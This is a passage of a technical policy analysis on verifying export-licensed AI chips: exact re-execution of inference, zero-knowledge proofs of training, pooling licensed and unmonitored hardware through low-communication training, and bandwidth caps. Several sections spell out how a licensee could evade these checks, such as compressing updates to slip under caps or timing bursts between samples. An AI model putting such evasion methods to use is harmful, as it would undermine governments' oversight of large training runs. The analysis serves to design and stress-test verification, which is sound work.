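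If the verifier accepts approximate matches for this reason, the licensee can hide data or extra work within the tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a preprint by the same author, reports that most of the variation is predictable. Under the same conditions, two widely used inference programs gave results that were identical in every bit, even on different chips of the same model. The exception was operations in which parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In these tests, only certain routines for models with compressed weights used such operations.

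For exact reproduction, the licensee has to record five things:

- the chip model;
- the exact weights;
- how it divided the model among chips;
- the software versions, including any custom code;
- the batch size at each pass through the model.

Only the batch size changes during normal inference, and recording it takes one whole number per pass. But small omissions elsewhere can matter. Switching from one version of Nvidia's software to another changed intermediate results by 1–5%.

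The verifier does not need the same chips. The preprint describes a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the program matched all 71 million numbers compared. It also matched the feed-forward block without error on four chip models. The reported comparisons cover only inference on one small model, and the program does not yet handle the design that most frontier models use.

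Checking a sample this way need not take much hardware. For 3,200 requests a day to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token (a word or part of a word), the preprint estimates that the arithmetic alone would take about three server processors. It estimates at least ten times as many once the program has to imitate the rounding.

The overhead for the licensee is disputed. Recording the batch size adds almost none, but some companies use software whose results do not depend on batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports a slowdown of about 20% for software of this kind that Thinking Machines Lab released in 2025, and cites a claim by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that its own version has minimal overhead. In an online discussion of verification plans, one commenter gave 5% for Thinking Machines and called the overhead quite low in general.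 Another found this promising but thought the overhead could be higher in the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to serve customers. These numbers come from different software and workloads, so a licence would need a measurement on the licensee's own system.

The verifier also has a reason not to want such software: making the answers independent of the batch size removes evidence of undeclared requests. If the batch size affects the rounding, a licensee that adds undeclared requests to a batch usually changes the declared answers slightly, and exact re-execution reveals the change.

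Tap prototypes are less advanced than those for re-execution. Companies already use ordinary taps at scale. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, has 60 devices that capture and timestamp its trading traffic. Researchers at Rice University have built a switch that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing. Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic at full speed in simple hardware, and says the combined tap still needs engineering validation and attack tests. Its error rate in a data centre has therefore not been measured.

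Training is harder to reproduce than inference because it adds a backward pass and constant exchanges between chips, and it uses the shared-total operations more often. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured the slowdown from removing these operations when training a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. Training took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with texts of 8,192. Larger runs often split each layer among the chips of a server, and with this arrangement the reproducible settings reduced communication speed by 64–89%. The researchers think custom software could avoid most of that loss, but they have not yet built it.

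### Proofs that reveal nothing else

The sealed environment requires the verifier's machines to handle the licensee's data, even if almost nothing can leave. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it proves mathematically that a statement is true while revealing nothing about the private data behind it. A licensee could prove, without showing anyone the weights, that a model it had committed to produced a certain answer.

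Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback until they require less computation. One existing system, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Checking only a sample of requests would make the proofs more feasible. If 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 only produced such proofs, they could check about 11,000 requests a day, and a day without failures would show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. This assumes that one proof covers a whole request. A commenter who had consulted specialists reported that each token in the context needs its own proof, which would increase the computation needed by several powers of ten.

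Existing proof systems also replace the chip's rounded arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the actual rounded operations for frontier pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a model.

In this design, the licensee commits before the run to its data, its starting weights and a description of one training step. During the run, taps hash the traffic between servers, and the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step. An auditor then picks a step and a random sample of entries from its results. The licensee repeats the step on its own chips and produces a proof that the chosen entries follow from the committed weights and data. If the auditor checks 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects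 1% of a result's entries is about 10^-20. Because the proof covers only a sample, it takes roughly 100,000 times less computation than a proof of the whole step.

The proposal is well suited to a compute limit because each proof carries a running total of the FLOP used so far, and the licensee cannot produce a valid proof once the total exceeds the declared maximum. Extra training steps would also produce undeclared traffic that the taps would count. However, the running total covers only the declared run. A second run on untapped chips would not add to it, so the verifier still needs to capture all traffic to conclude that no prohibited run took place.

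Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost of proofs for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with a training budget of $100 million. They suggest the following mixture of checks for a run of 100,000 steps.

| Check | Time on 1,024 chips | Cost of one | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
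| Six consecutive layers | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| One full training step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is about 0.33% of the budget. A verifier who only wanted to check the compute limit could spend just $15,000 to $25,000 on proofs, because a larger model, more data or more steps would obviously contradict the commitments. For example, if the licensee trained on twice the declared data, seven random checks of the inputs would have a 99% chance of revealing it. Making the training reproducible accounts for most of the expense and brings the overall estimate to 2–10% of the budget. Baker and colleagues had earlier reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

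Apart from the slowdown measured on eight chips, these figures are largely calculated from assumptions about how fast chips can produce proofs and how much work each multiplication adds. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full backward pass in the chips' own arithmetic, even for a model with a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest step and say that failure would force a redesign. The taps also have to match bytes on a cable with numbers in the model, but Nvidia's communication software has no stable public format for this. The estimate of about 36 months to a deployable proof of concept depends on progress on both problems.

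The design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, although most frontier models now work this way. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and traffic between chips inside one server. A licensee could therefore carry out a lawful run and be unable to prove by this method that it was lawful. If the licence accepted no other evidence, it would in effect forbid common training methods at any scale.

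### Telling a fault from cheating

An audit can fail in three ways. If the licensee cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the audit outright. If the data matches but re-running the work gives a different result, the licensee may have lied about the work, recorded the wrong settings or had a faulty chip. If the three clusters in the sealed environment disagree, the fault may lie with the verifier's equipment, and no verdict leaves the environment.

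Chips sometimes compute a wrong result without any warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a rate of one such silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The example fleet runs up to 2.4 million chip-hours a day, which would produce 24 to 240 silent errors. A single error looks the same as deliberate tampering, so a licensee could try to pass off small changes as chip errors.

The numbers are much more favourable for a compute limit. Suppose the verifier re-runs 3,000 pieces of work a day, each lasting one chip-hour. Silent errors would spoil between one every three days and one a month. A prohibited run spread over the year and declared as something else would take up 7.9% of the fleet's time, so about 237 of the 3,000 would fail every day. This requires the verifier to sample in proportion to chip time, but even with a rough sample, silent errors and a prohibited run are hard to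 confuse.

Mistakes in the records can cause as many failures as cheating. If the licensee updates its software but logs the old version, every sample from the affected servers may fail at once. The verifier can let the licensee name the correct version and run the samples again. An exact match on hundreds of samples would be convincing, because a licensee that had really been training a hidden model could hardly find a software version that reproduced every declared answer. The test is less clear when re-execution reproduces the answers only approximately.

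The verifier might also cause failures on purpose. If its cluster in the sealed environment does not confirm a match, the missing confirmation conveys one bit of information about the data inside. Cankaya would have both sides test the system beforehand to learn how often it fails innocently, and agree on how many faults to permit before they investigate. The two sides also need to agree on a sequence of further disclosures that ends in a finding of error or bad faith, but the draft leaves the content of that sequence to negotiators. A licence would have to specify the sequence before the first shipment, including how long the licensee has to explain a mismatch and what happens to its remaining orders in the meantime.

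## Training spread over licensed and unmonitored hardware

Suppose an audit finds nothing wrong with the example fleet. The fleet's records are complete and show that its chips used 4×10^25 FLOP on one declared model during the year, well under the limit of 10^26. Meanwhile, an unmonitored data centre has used 7×10^25 FLOP on the same model, and the two sites have been exchanging updates. The joint run therefore used 1.1×10^26 FLOP, 10% over the limit, although each site stayed below it.

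The partners don't have to train at the same time. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition, held from June to August 2026, in which independent participants took turns improving a model with 10 billion weights. Each started from the best version so far, and a better one replaced it 203 times in 70 days. A licensee could likewise train a model to 9×10^25 FLOP and hand the weights to somebody else to train further. A licence that counts all the training behind one set of weights forbids this, but the licensee's records don't cover training done after the weights leave.

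### How training over slow links works

In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips work on different parts of the data and average their updates after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over the internet would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), a method that Google researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent. All groups start with the same weights, and each trains its own copy for H steps on its own data. With M groups, the average change is

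Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m),

where θ_start stands for the shared weights and θ_m for group m's weights after H steps. A second optimiser uses Δ to update the shared weights, every group receives the result, and the cycle starts again. A larger H means less traffic, but the copies drift further apart between exchanges, which makes their average less useful.

The groups can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each group sends 64 of every 4,096 values, rounds them to 2 bits each, and carries most of the remainder over to the next exchange. This makes each exchange more than 146 times smaller. The groups exchange updates every 30 steps, so total traffic is roughly 4,400 times lower than if they sent full updates after every step.

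A group trains alone between exchanges, so a verifier who re-executes a stretch of training from that period will reproduce the licensee's weights and see no trace of a partner. The partner's work enters at the exchanges, where the weights change by more than the licensee's own data can explain. The verifier therefore also has to check the exchanges and ask where each incoming update came from.

### The public record

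Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens and published the results in March 2026. Anyone could join the training run, and at least 70 participants did at some point. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, contributed to each exchange of updates over ordinary internet connections. The chips computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with a model of 10 billion weights, the chips were computing 82.1% of the time.

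The model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. The comparison is loose because the data and training methods also differed. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman (2026) calls Covenant-72B the largest published training run of the DiLoCo family as of May 2026 and puts its computation at 4.8×10^23 FLOP. The example limit is about 200 times that.

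Google's work is smaller in scale but more relevant to pooling. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. In this version, a central program merges the updates that have arrived without waiting for slow or missing groups of chips. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) used it to combine two generations of Google's chips in one run. The slower groups trailed by 18% even before the researchers added further delays, yet the model was as good as one from a fully synchronised run. Licensed chips and outside hardware would therefore not need to match to be pooled in one run.

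Extra groups could also join and leave during training. One run with four permanent groups and up to twelve temporary ones finished in 62% of the usual time with no loss of quality. A licensee could likewise lend chips only at night, when customers need fewer of them. These experiments used a model with 2 billion weights, and the largest model in the paper's quality comparisons had 9 billion. The large-scale resilience tests used simulated hardware failures. At the failure rate expected of 1.2 million chips, the method kept 88% of the capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that drops faulty groups.

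Every group in these runs holds a complete copy of the model. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a run from about mid-2026 that split a model with 100 billion weights among sites, so no site needed enough memory to hold all of it. Training was about 65% as fast as in a single data centre. But the run lasted two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that is about 6.6×10^20 FLOP, less than one seven-hundredth of the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-weight model on four internet-connected nodes. Model size is a poor guide to how much training took place in such demonstrations.

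Large companies already train across several data centres. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* cites Google's description of synchronous training across sites and a Microsoft executive's view that training across data centres is inevitable at the largest scales. Training runs over the public internet are therefore a poor guide to what a well-funded partner with private links could do.

### Rahman's estimate for small sites

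Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a simulation to study whether a developer could avoid monitoring by dividing its hardware among sites too small to register. The size limit comes from a treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, under which any site with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to register. The simulated sites are connected at 100 megabits per second, and the developer has 740 days to finish training.

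The simulator starts with the number of operations the chips perform and subtracts the losses from infrequent exchanges, compression and the averaging of many copies to get the equivalent computation in a single data centre. It then makes a further deduction for model size, because small sites have little memory and the developer has to train a smaller model on more data than would be efficient.

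| Data-centre equivalent (FLOP) | Rule that uses this threshold | Hardware cost | Operations left after distribution losses | Equivalent after the model-size deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Proposed treaty | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3×10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | $31 million | 37% | 6.4×10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1×10^25 |

A tenfold increase from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP raises the cost about 120-fold, and the model would only match one from an efficient run a fifth the size. Rahman thinks the model-size deduction is too harsh when the excess data is moderate, because developers often prefer smaller models that are cheaper to run. Even so, the waste is large. At Rahman's prices, $3.8 billion buys about 75,000 H100-class chips, which provide 56 million chip-days over 740 days, about 19 times what the run needs in the worked example.

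The cost estimates are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extended them by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. Covenant-72B, a test at larger scale, compressed updates 146-fold with little loss of quality, while the simulator had originally assumed 16-fold. But the three thresholds in the table are about 2, 20 and 200 times Covenant's total computation, so the estimates deserve less confidence as the threshold rises.

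Some assumptions favour the developer, namely that it has enough fresh text for any run, keeps the operation secret for up to two years, and never has to wait for a late site. On the other hand, methods are still improving. Rahman considers it a robust finding that small sites could cross the thresholds, but sees substantial uncertainty in the precise values above 10^26 FLOP.

The $3.8 billion figure probably overstates the difficulty under an export licence. No general registration rule is in force, so the outside partner can use a hall with several thousand chips. The licensed fleet is also a large site with fast internal links. Two or three large groups would avoid much of the loss from averaging hundreds of small ones, and their memory could hold a bigger model. Rahman also finds that costs rise much less steeply when sites can be larger.

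### Measures against pooling

Rahman rates possible countermeasures separately against states and against everyone else. The ratings are judgements, not test results.

A chip registry with location checks rates high against private actors and medium against states. Spreading a run over many sites wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips and must hide more of them from the registry. But a developer that can mix chip generations can combine new, tracked chips with old, unregistered ones. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that the absolute number of untracked chips matters even if the registry covers a large share. A registry that listed 99% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate would still miss about 202,000, about 25 times the 7,900 needed to complete a run at the limit in a year.

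Registration rules could also count memory. The existing proposals measure a site only by its computing power, so a developer can choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed and train a larger model without registering. Rahman would require a site to register if it exceeds either the computing power or the memory of 16 H100s. In the simulation, this reduces the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion, and makes a 10^25 FLOP run about 50% more expensive. The developer can respond by splitting the model among sites, as the Orion run did, though this is less efficient. Barnett suggests lowering the registration threshold if a memory rule is not enough, but warns that this would make chip tracking harder and more intrusive.

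Whistleblower programmes rate high against private actors because setting up and maintaining hundreds of sites takes many people. They rate low against states because a foreign programme cannot easily reach their staff. Rahman would extend the rewards proposed for reports of chip smuggling to reports of unauthorised training. However, a licensee with a single outside partner would have fewer potential informants than the operation in the study, because it would need far fewer people.

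Financial records are most useful for detecting large purchases. A private company would struggle to hide billions of dollars' worth of chips, but could probably hide $1.6 million worth. Rahman compares splitting up chip orders to splitting up bank deposits to stay below a reporting threshold, a practice investigators know how to detect. A licence could give auditors access to the licensee's accounts, where payments to another data centre operator, shared ownership or an unexplained network contract might point to a partner.

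Short-notice inspections have a medium rating against both groups. Inspectors may find evidence at one site that leads them to the others, but Google's experiments suggest that a training run could continue after losing a site. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

Monitoring internet traffic is very unlikely to catch this kind of training, whoever the operator is. Most traffic is encrypted, and in Rahman's model a site can take part in a run above 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average upload speed of a US internet connection. The operator can also vary the timing of transfers and route the data through intermediaries. Barnett mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns, but thinks competent opponents might evade detection.

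The low rating applies to the public internet. Taps on the licensed fleet's own links would be more useful, because the licensee would have to disguise a partner's updates as declared work or bring them in over a link the verifier doesn't know about.

### Sampling all owners together

Shavit's proposal to sample chips from all owners as if they formed one fleet addresses pooling more directly. A licensing government could begin with its own licensees by putting the same inspection terms in every licence. Sampling would reveal traces of a shared run, but the verifier would also have to recognise that they came from the same run. For example, three licensees might each present a genuine transcript for 4×10^25 FLOP spent training the same model.

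The exchanges may help here because they repeatedly bring the copies back to the same weights. Partners should therefore hold nearly identical models, whereas separately trained models differ throughout. A trusted cluster could compare snapshots from different licensees without revealing one company's weights to another. The method would need testing, because partners might divide the model differently among their chips or alter the weights to hide the match.

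The same problem arises with cloud customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that each provider records only the usage of its own service, and that a customer turned away by one provider can divide its work among several others. Classifiers also become less accurate when training is spread across providers. The verifier would therefore need every provider to report each customer's chip-hours under an identity that the customer cannot change between contracts.

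Joint sampling still leaves out smuggled chips and chips whose owner is unknown, which are the most likely source of outside help.

### What the example licensee can claim

Unexplained time on the licensed chips and computation on outside hardware both count towards the same 10^26 FLOP. An audit of the licensee can reduce the unexplained time, but it reveals very little about the outside hardware.

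Suppose the audit leaves 2% of the fleet's time unexplained, enough for about 2.5×10^25 FLOP, and no declared training went into the suspected model. To rule out a prohibited run, the verifier must be confident that outside chips contributed less than 7.5×10^25 FLOP, an amount that about 5,900 chips could perform in a year. Even the lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled recently is well above 5,900.

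A better audit would hardly change the result. If the unexplained share fell to 0.5%, the number of outside chips the verifier could tolerate would rise only to about 7,400. The claim that no prohibited run used the licensed chips is therefore only as reliable as the verifier's estimate of outside computing power, unless the licensee can show that its chips contributed nothing.

The licensee can avoid relying on this estimate by claiming only that its chips contributed no more than 2.5×10^25 FLOP to any undeclared training. If it also declared a run of 4×10^25 FLOP, the unexplained time might have gone into the same model, so the most it can claim is that its chips contributed no more than 6.5×10^25 FLOP to any one set of weights. This claim remains true even if an outside partner trained the model further or somebody continued training from weights that the licensee had published. The licensing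 government could likewise write the condition as a cap on how much compute the exported chips may contribute to any one model.

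## Limiting the links between chips so that large training cannot run

Limiting the links between chips can show that they were incapable of a large training run, without accounting for what they did. For instance, Scher and Thiergart suggest capping the data that passes between groups of 128 chips. Such a cap would slow exchanges with outside hardware as much as exchanges with the next rack, so if it works, it also protects against pooling licensed chips with unmonitored ones. The verifier would then depend much less on estimates of how much unmonitored hardware exists.

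### Why training needs faster links than inference

Training and inference both move a lot of data among the dozens or hundreds of chips that share one copy of a model. In conventional training, the copies also have to average their gradients, which are lists with one adjustment for every weight, before each new step can begin, whereas copies used for inference don't need to exchange data with each other.

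Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per adjustment, its gradient takes up 1.34 TB, and each group has to send and receive that much at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is

2 × 1.34×10^12 ÷ 10 ≈ 2.7×10^11 bytes per second,

which they round to 10^11. For inference, they assume a rack of 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token:

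72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4×10^6 bytes per second.

This rounds to 10^6, so training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic. Both figures are rough, but a tenfold error in either would still leave plenty of room for a cap between them. With a cap of 1 MB per second, a group would need more than 15 days to send a single gradient.

The example fleet needs a much smaller slowdown than that. A run at the limit takes 7.9% of the fleet's year, so if the cap makes training at least 12.6 times less efficient, the whole fleet cannot finish the run within the year. A verifier who assumes the chips work at full theoretical speed would want a factor of about 31. Because the licence counts all the training behind one set of weights, however long it takes, a five-year licence raises these factors to 63 and nearly 160.

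### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a cap using real chips. Aaron Scher, who had co-written the 2024 report recommending the idea, supervised the work. They used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, joined by an Ethernet link that could carry 12.5 GB per second. A small program on each server counted the data passing in and out and sent the totals to a database every 15 seconds.

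They fine-tuned two language models across both servers, one with 8 billion weights and the other a smaller mixture-of-experts model. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB per second. A model with 70 billion weights answering text questions produced about 10 KB per second. Image generation, which produces larger files than text, peaked near 0.7 MB per second at one request every two seconds. Short videos caused less traffic than images because the chips took so long to compute them.

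Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 MB per second. They also set an alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour. A server that generated images at its peak rate for a full hour would trigger the alarm, because it would send 2.5 GB.

They then tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, set to exchange updates every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still produced spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second, which set off the alarm. If the limit had been a hard cap, the 100 GB of exchanges would have taken 28 hours.

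This was basic DiLoCo, without compression. With the 146-fold compression used for Covenant-72B, the 100 GB would shrink to roughly 1 GB, which could pass under the cap in 17 minutes without setting off the hourly alarm. Nobody has reported trying this against the prototype, which would be an obvious next test.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge other limits of the prototype. They tested it on four chips with small models, far below the scale of a production cluster, and set the thresholds largely by looking at graphs. The counting program runs on the licensee's servers, so the licensee could easily falsify its readings. It monitors only the main network card and the connections inside each server, not the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines. A licensee could also time short bursts of traffic to fall between the 15-second samples until the hourly total revealed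 them, though a hard limit would prevent such bursts.

The cap would slow compliant licensees every time they loaded a model. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight model is 140 GB and would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending new weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them before passing them on.

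### Putting the cap in hardware

Kulp and colleagues proposed the idea in 2024, before the prototype existed. Their "Fixed Set" is a small number of chips with fast links to one another that cannot easily connect to any others. The manufacturer would sell the chips in this form, so the buyer would never control the setting. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the conditions BIS could attach to exports. It estimates that some of the listed mechanisms would take years to secure, and suggests giving companies time to comply.

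For chips already in use, the limiter has to go on the network. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design has built a prototype that caps traffic at each tray, the shelf of a rack that holds a few chips. It uses data processing units, which are programmable network processors that sit between a server and its network cable. According to Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, the links between racks in leading data centres now carry 100 to 800 gigabits per second. A 400-gigabit link moves 50 GB per second, which is 50,000 times the prototype's cap of 1 MB per second, and a fault or a changed setting in the limiter would restore that capacity at once. Slow cables and ports would be safer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions low-bandwidth cabling as one way to allow inference but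 not training.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* gives the most detailed design, which the company has not yet built or tested against attacks. The design would cap each rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips at 1 gigabit per second, or 125 MB per second. This is 125 times the prototype's limit, partly because it covers a whole rack and partly to leave room for customers who send many images. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 also suggests that a busy rack would need slightly more than the prototype's 1 MB per second, even for text alone.

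Lucid Computing adds a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen rack, and racks cannot contact one another directly. This is meant to stop a licensee from splitting one large model across racks, because each rack would have to pass its intermediate results to the particular rack that holds the next part. The slowdown is at least

t × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × c).

Here t is the number of tokens per second a rack could process without the cap, S is the number of racks the model occupies, b is the number of bytes that cross each boundary per token, c is the cap, and f is the share of racks for which a given message is useful. For a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the size the racks are meant to serve, the design brief uses t = 12,000, S = 16, b = 33,000, f = 1/16 and c = 125 million. This gives a slowdown factor of about 1,500, or about 370 if the licensee compresses the messages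 fourfold. The company generated the appendix containing these calculations with the AI model Claude, so they need independent checking.

The formula also implies that a licensee could reduce the slowdown by choosing which racks sit behind which router. If it filled one router's racks with copies of the same part of the model, every message would reach a useful destination and f would rise to 1. The slowdown with compression would then fall to about 25, and the example fleet could finish a run at the limit in two years. The appendix therefore recommends that an auditor assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically.

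A prohibited run could use a smaller model. At six operations per weight per token, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a trillion-weight model on almost 17 trillion tokens. The appendix assumes that lean training takes 8 bytes of memory per weight, so this model would need 8 TB. A group of 128 H100s has about 10 TB, so each group could hold a complete copy, and the groups would have to exchange only occasional updates. Random routing would hardly help, since every group needs the same update.

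With 32-bit values and Covenant's compression, one update of this model would be about 27 GB. Sending it would take under four minutes at Lucid Computing's cap and 7.6 hours at the prototype's. If the groups trained for 500 steps of 10 seconds between exchanges, the slower cap would make the run take about 6.5 times as long, which would not make it infeasible on the example fleet. This calculation favours the licensee, because it leaves out the time to receive other groups' updates and the quality lost by averaging many copies. But it shows that a cap with a very large margin against conventional training may have little or none against the best low-communication methods. Lucid Computing presents its design mainly as a deterrent to training models larger than today's.

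### Reinforcement learning and light fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. Most of the computation goes into writing the answers, which is inference. A licensee could have hundreds of capped groups write answers and send them as ordinary text to a single group that updates the weights.

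The updated weights must then return to the groups that write the answers. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, at one byte per weight, each group must receive 671 GB, which takes 1.5 hours at 125 MB per second and almost eight days at 1 MB per second. A strict cap would therefore slow the process considerably. However, delivering new weights looks the same as loading a model to serve customers. A licence that exempts model loading from the cap would also exempt this transfer, the largest in reinforcement learning, unless a trusted server confirms that the verifier has approved the weights.

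Light fine-tuning avoids most of this obstacle. With a method called LoRA, the licensee trains only a small fraction of the weights. If that fraction were 0.1%, an update for the same model would be about 1.3 GB and would take 22 minutes to send, even at 1 MB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a cap could prevent either kind of training. Lucid Computing excludes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within one rack from its claims.

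How much this matters depends on whether the licence counts the compute used to generate answers for training towards its limit. Scher and colleagues define a training run to include reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but a licence would also have to settle this question. If that compute counts, a licensee could reach 10^26 FLOP mostly through inference, and the verifier would have to find out what the answers were for, which the cap on links was supposed to make unnecessary. If it does not count, the licensee could lawfully use most of its chips to improve one model.

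A low limit on fine-tuning would be even harder to enforce this way. Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training added to an existing model. At the efficiency in the worked example, a single group of 128 chips would reach that limit in 23 days without sending data outside the group. The same group would need more than 60 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so training inside one group is a concern only if the licence includes such a low limit. Barnett expects that future methods may make training and inference even harder to tell apart.

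### Switching the chips off

The strictest way to make chips incapable of prohibited training is to cut their power. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires chips to be off whenever the available checks cannot give enough assurance, and requires inspectors or approved devices to continually confirm that they stay off. Barnett describes shutting chips down as a last resort, with inspectors from rival states checking that the hardware has no power.

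A power meter works much better on chips that are switched off than on a busy fleet. Any substantial reading is a violation, so the verifier does not have to estimate the energy per operation or account for reinforcement learning, compression and fine-tuning. But the inventory is harder to check, because a chip without power cannot sign a challenge. The verifier would have to rely on seals, cameras and visits to show that the chips had not been moved to another site where they could be switched on.

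If the chips are switched off, the licensee loses all use of them. At the mid-2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the example fleet of 100,000 chips cost $3.1 billion. Lucid Computing uses an illustrative value of $2 to $4 for an hour of one chip's time, so a year of lost use would be worth $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion. The licensee could keep some chips on and still be unable to complete the prohibited run, but the number would have to be below 7,900 for a one-year licence, or about 3,200 if the verifier assumes the chips run at full theoretical speed. Few companies would buy 100,000 chips on those terms. Switching off makes more sense as a temporary measure, such as when a hall's limiters have failed or while the two sides settle a dispute.

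A bandwidth cap costs far less but still restricts the business. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that software monitors and limiters would take a couple of person-weeks to install. Lucid Computing's version requires that every rack only answer requests. When a model needs to search the web or run code, a system outside the rack has to do it and submit the result as a new request. That request may go to a different rack, so it has to include the whole conversation so far, which the new rack must process again. Researchers who debug programs directly on the chips would have to work elsewhere.

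| Form | What the verifier must keep confirming | What the licensee gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Software monitor | The readings are genuine and include every link | A few weeks of engineering time |
| Limiters on the network | Every link out of every group has a working limiter | Large training on these chips, and some flexibility and speed in inference |
| Fixed sets from the manufacturer | Nobody has altered the hardware or added a link | The same, with no way to reverse it later |
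| Power off | The chips have no power and are still in place | All use of the chips |

### Proving that the cap covers every link

The verifier needs continuous evidence that no group of chips had a fast link to anything outside the group, rather than a log of what each chip computed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin outline a procedure in which the licensee must attest that the monitor accounts for all links between servers and that nobody has tampered with its readings. The evidence must still be complete, but it has to cover every link instead of every job.

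Cables are easier to inspect than past computation, since a verifier can trace and photograph them. But the position of the limiter matters. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that much of the traffic between servers never rises above the lowest level of the network, so a tap higher up misses it. A limiter at the entrance to a hall would likewise not prevent training across the racks inside. The verifier also has to cover storage networks, management networks, wireless devices and drives carried by hand. A technician who moves a 4 TB drive between groups once a day transfers an average of 46 MB per second, far above the prototype's cap.

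Random inspection can help because a prohibited run needs many groups. One group of 128 chips provides about 47,000 chip-days a year, so the run would have to link at least 62 of the example fleet's 781 groups. If 62 groups had a hidden fast link, 28 random checks would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them, as in the search for missing chips. The inspector would still have to recognise the link, and the licensee could unplug it before the visit. Cameras and seals therefore have to cover the time between inspections.

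Gaps in this evidence count against the same budget as gaps in an activity log. For each day that the verifier cannot confirm a group's cap, it has to treat 128 chip-days as available for training. If it lacked evidence for 5% of the groups all year, it would have to allow for 1.8 million chip-days, well over half of a run at the limit. Equipment failures need not add to that total, because engineers can design a limiter to cut the link when it fails. The licensee then loses service until someone repairs the limiter, but the verifier loses no evidence, whereas a broken logging device leaves a permanent gap in the record.
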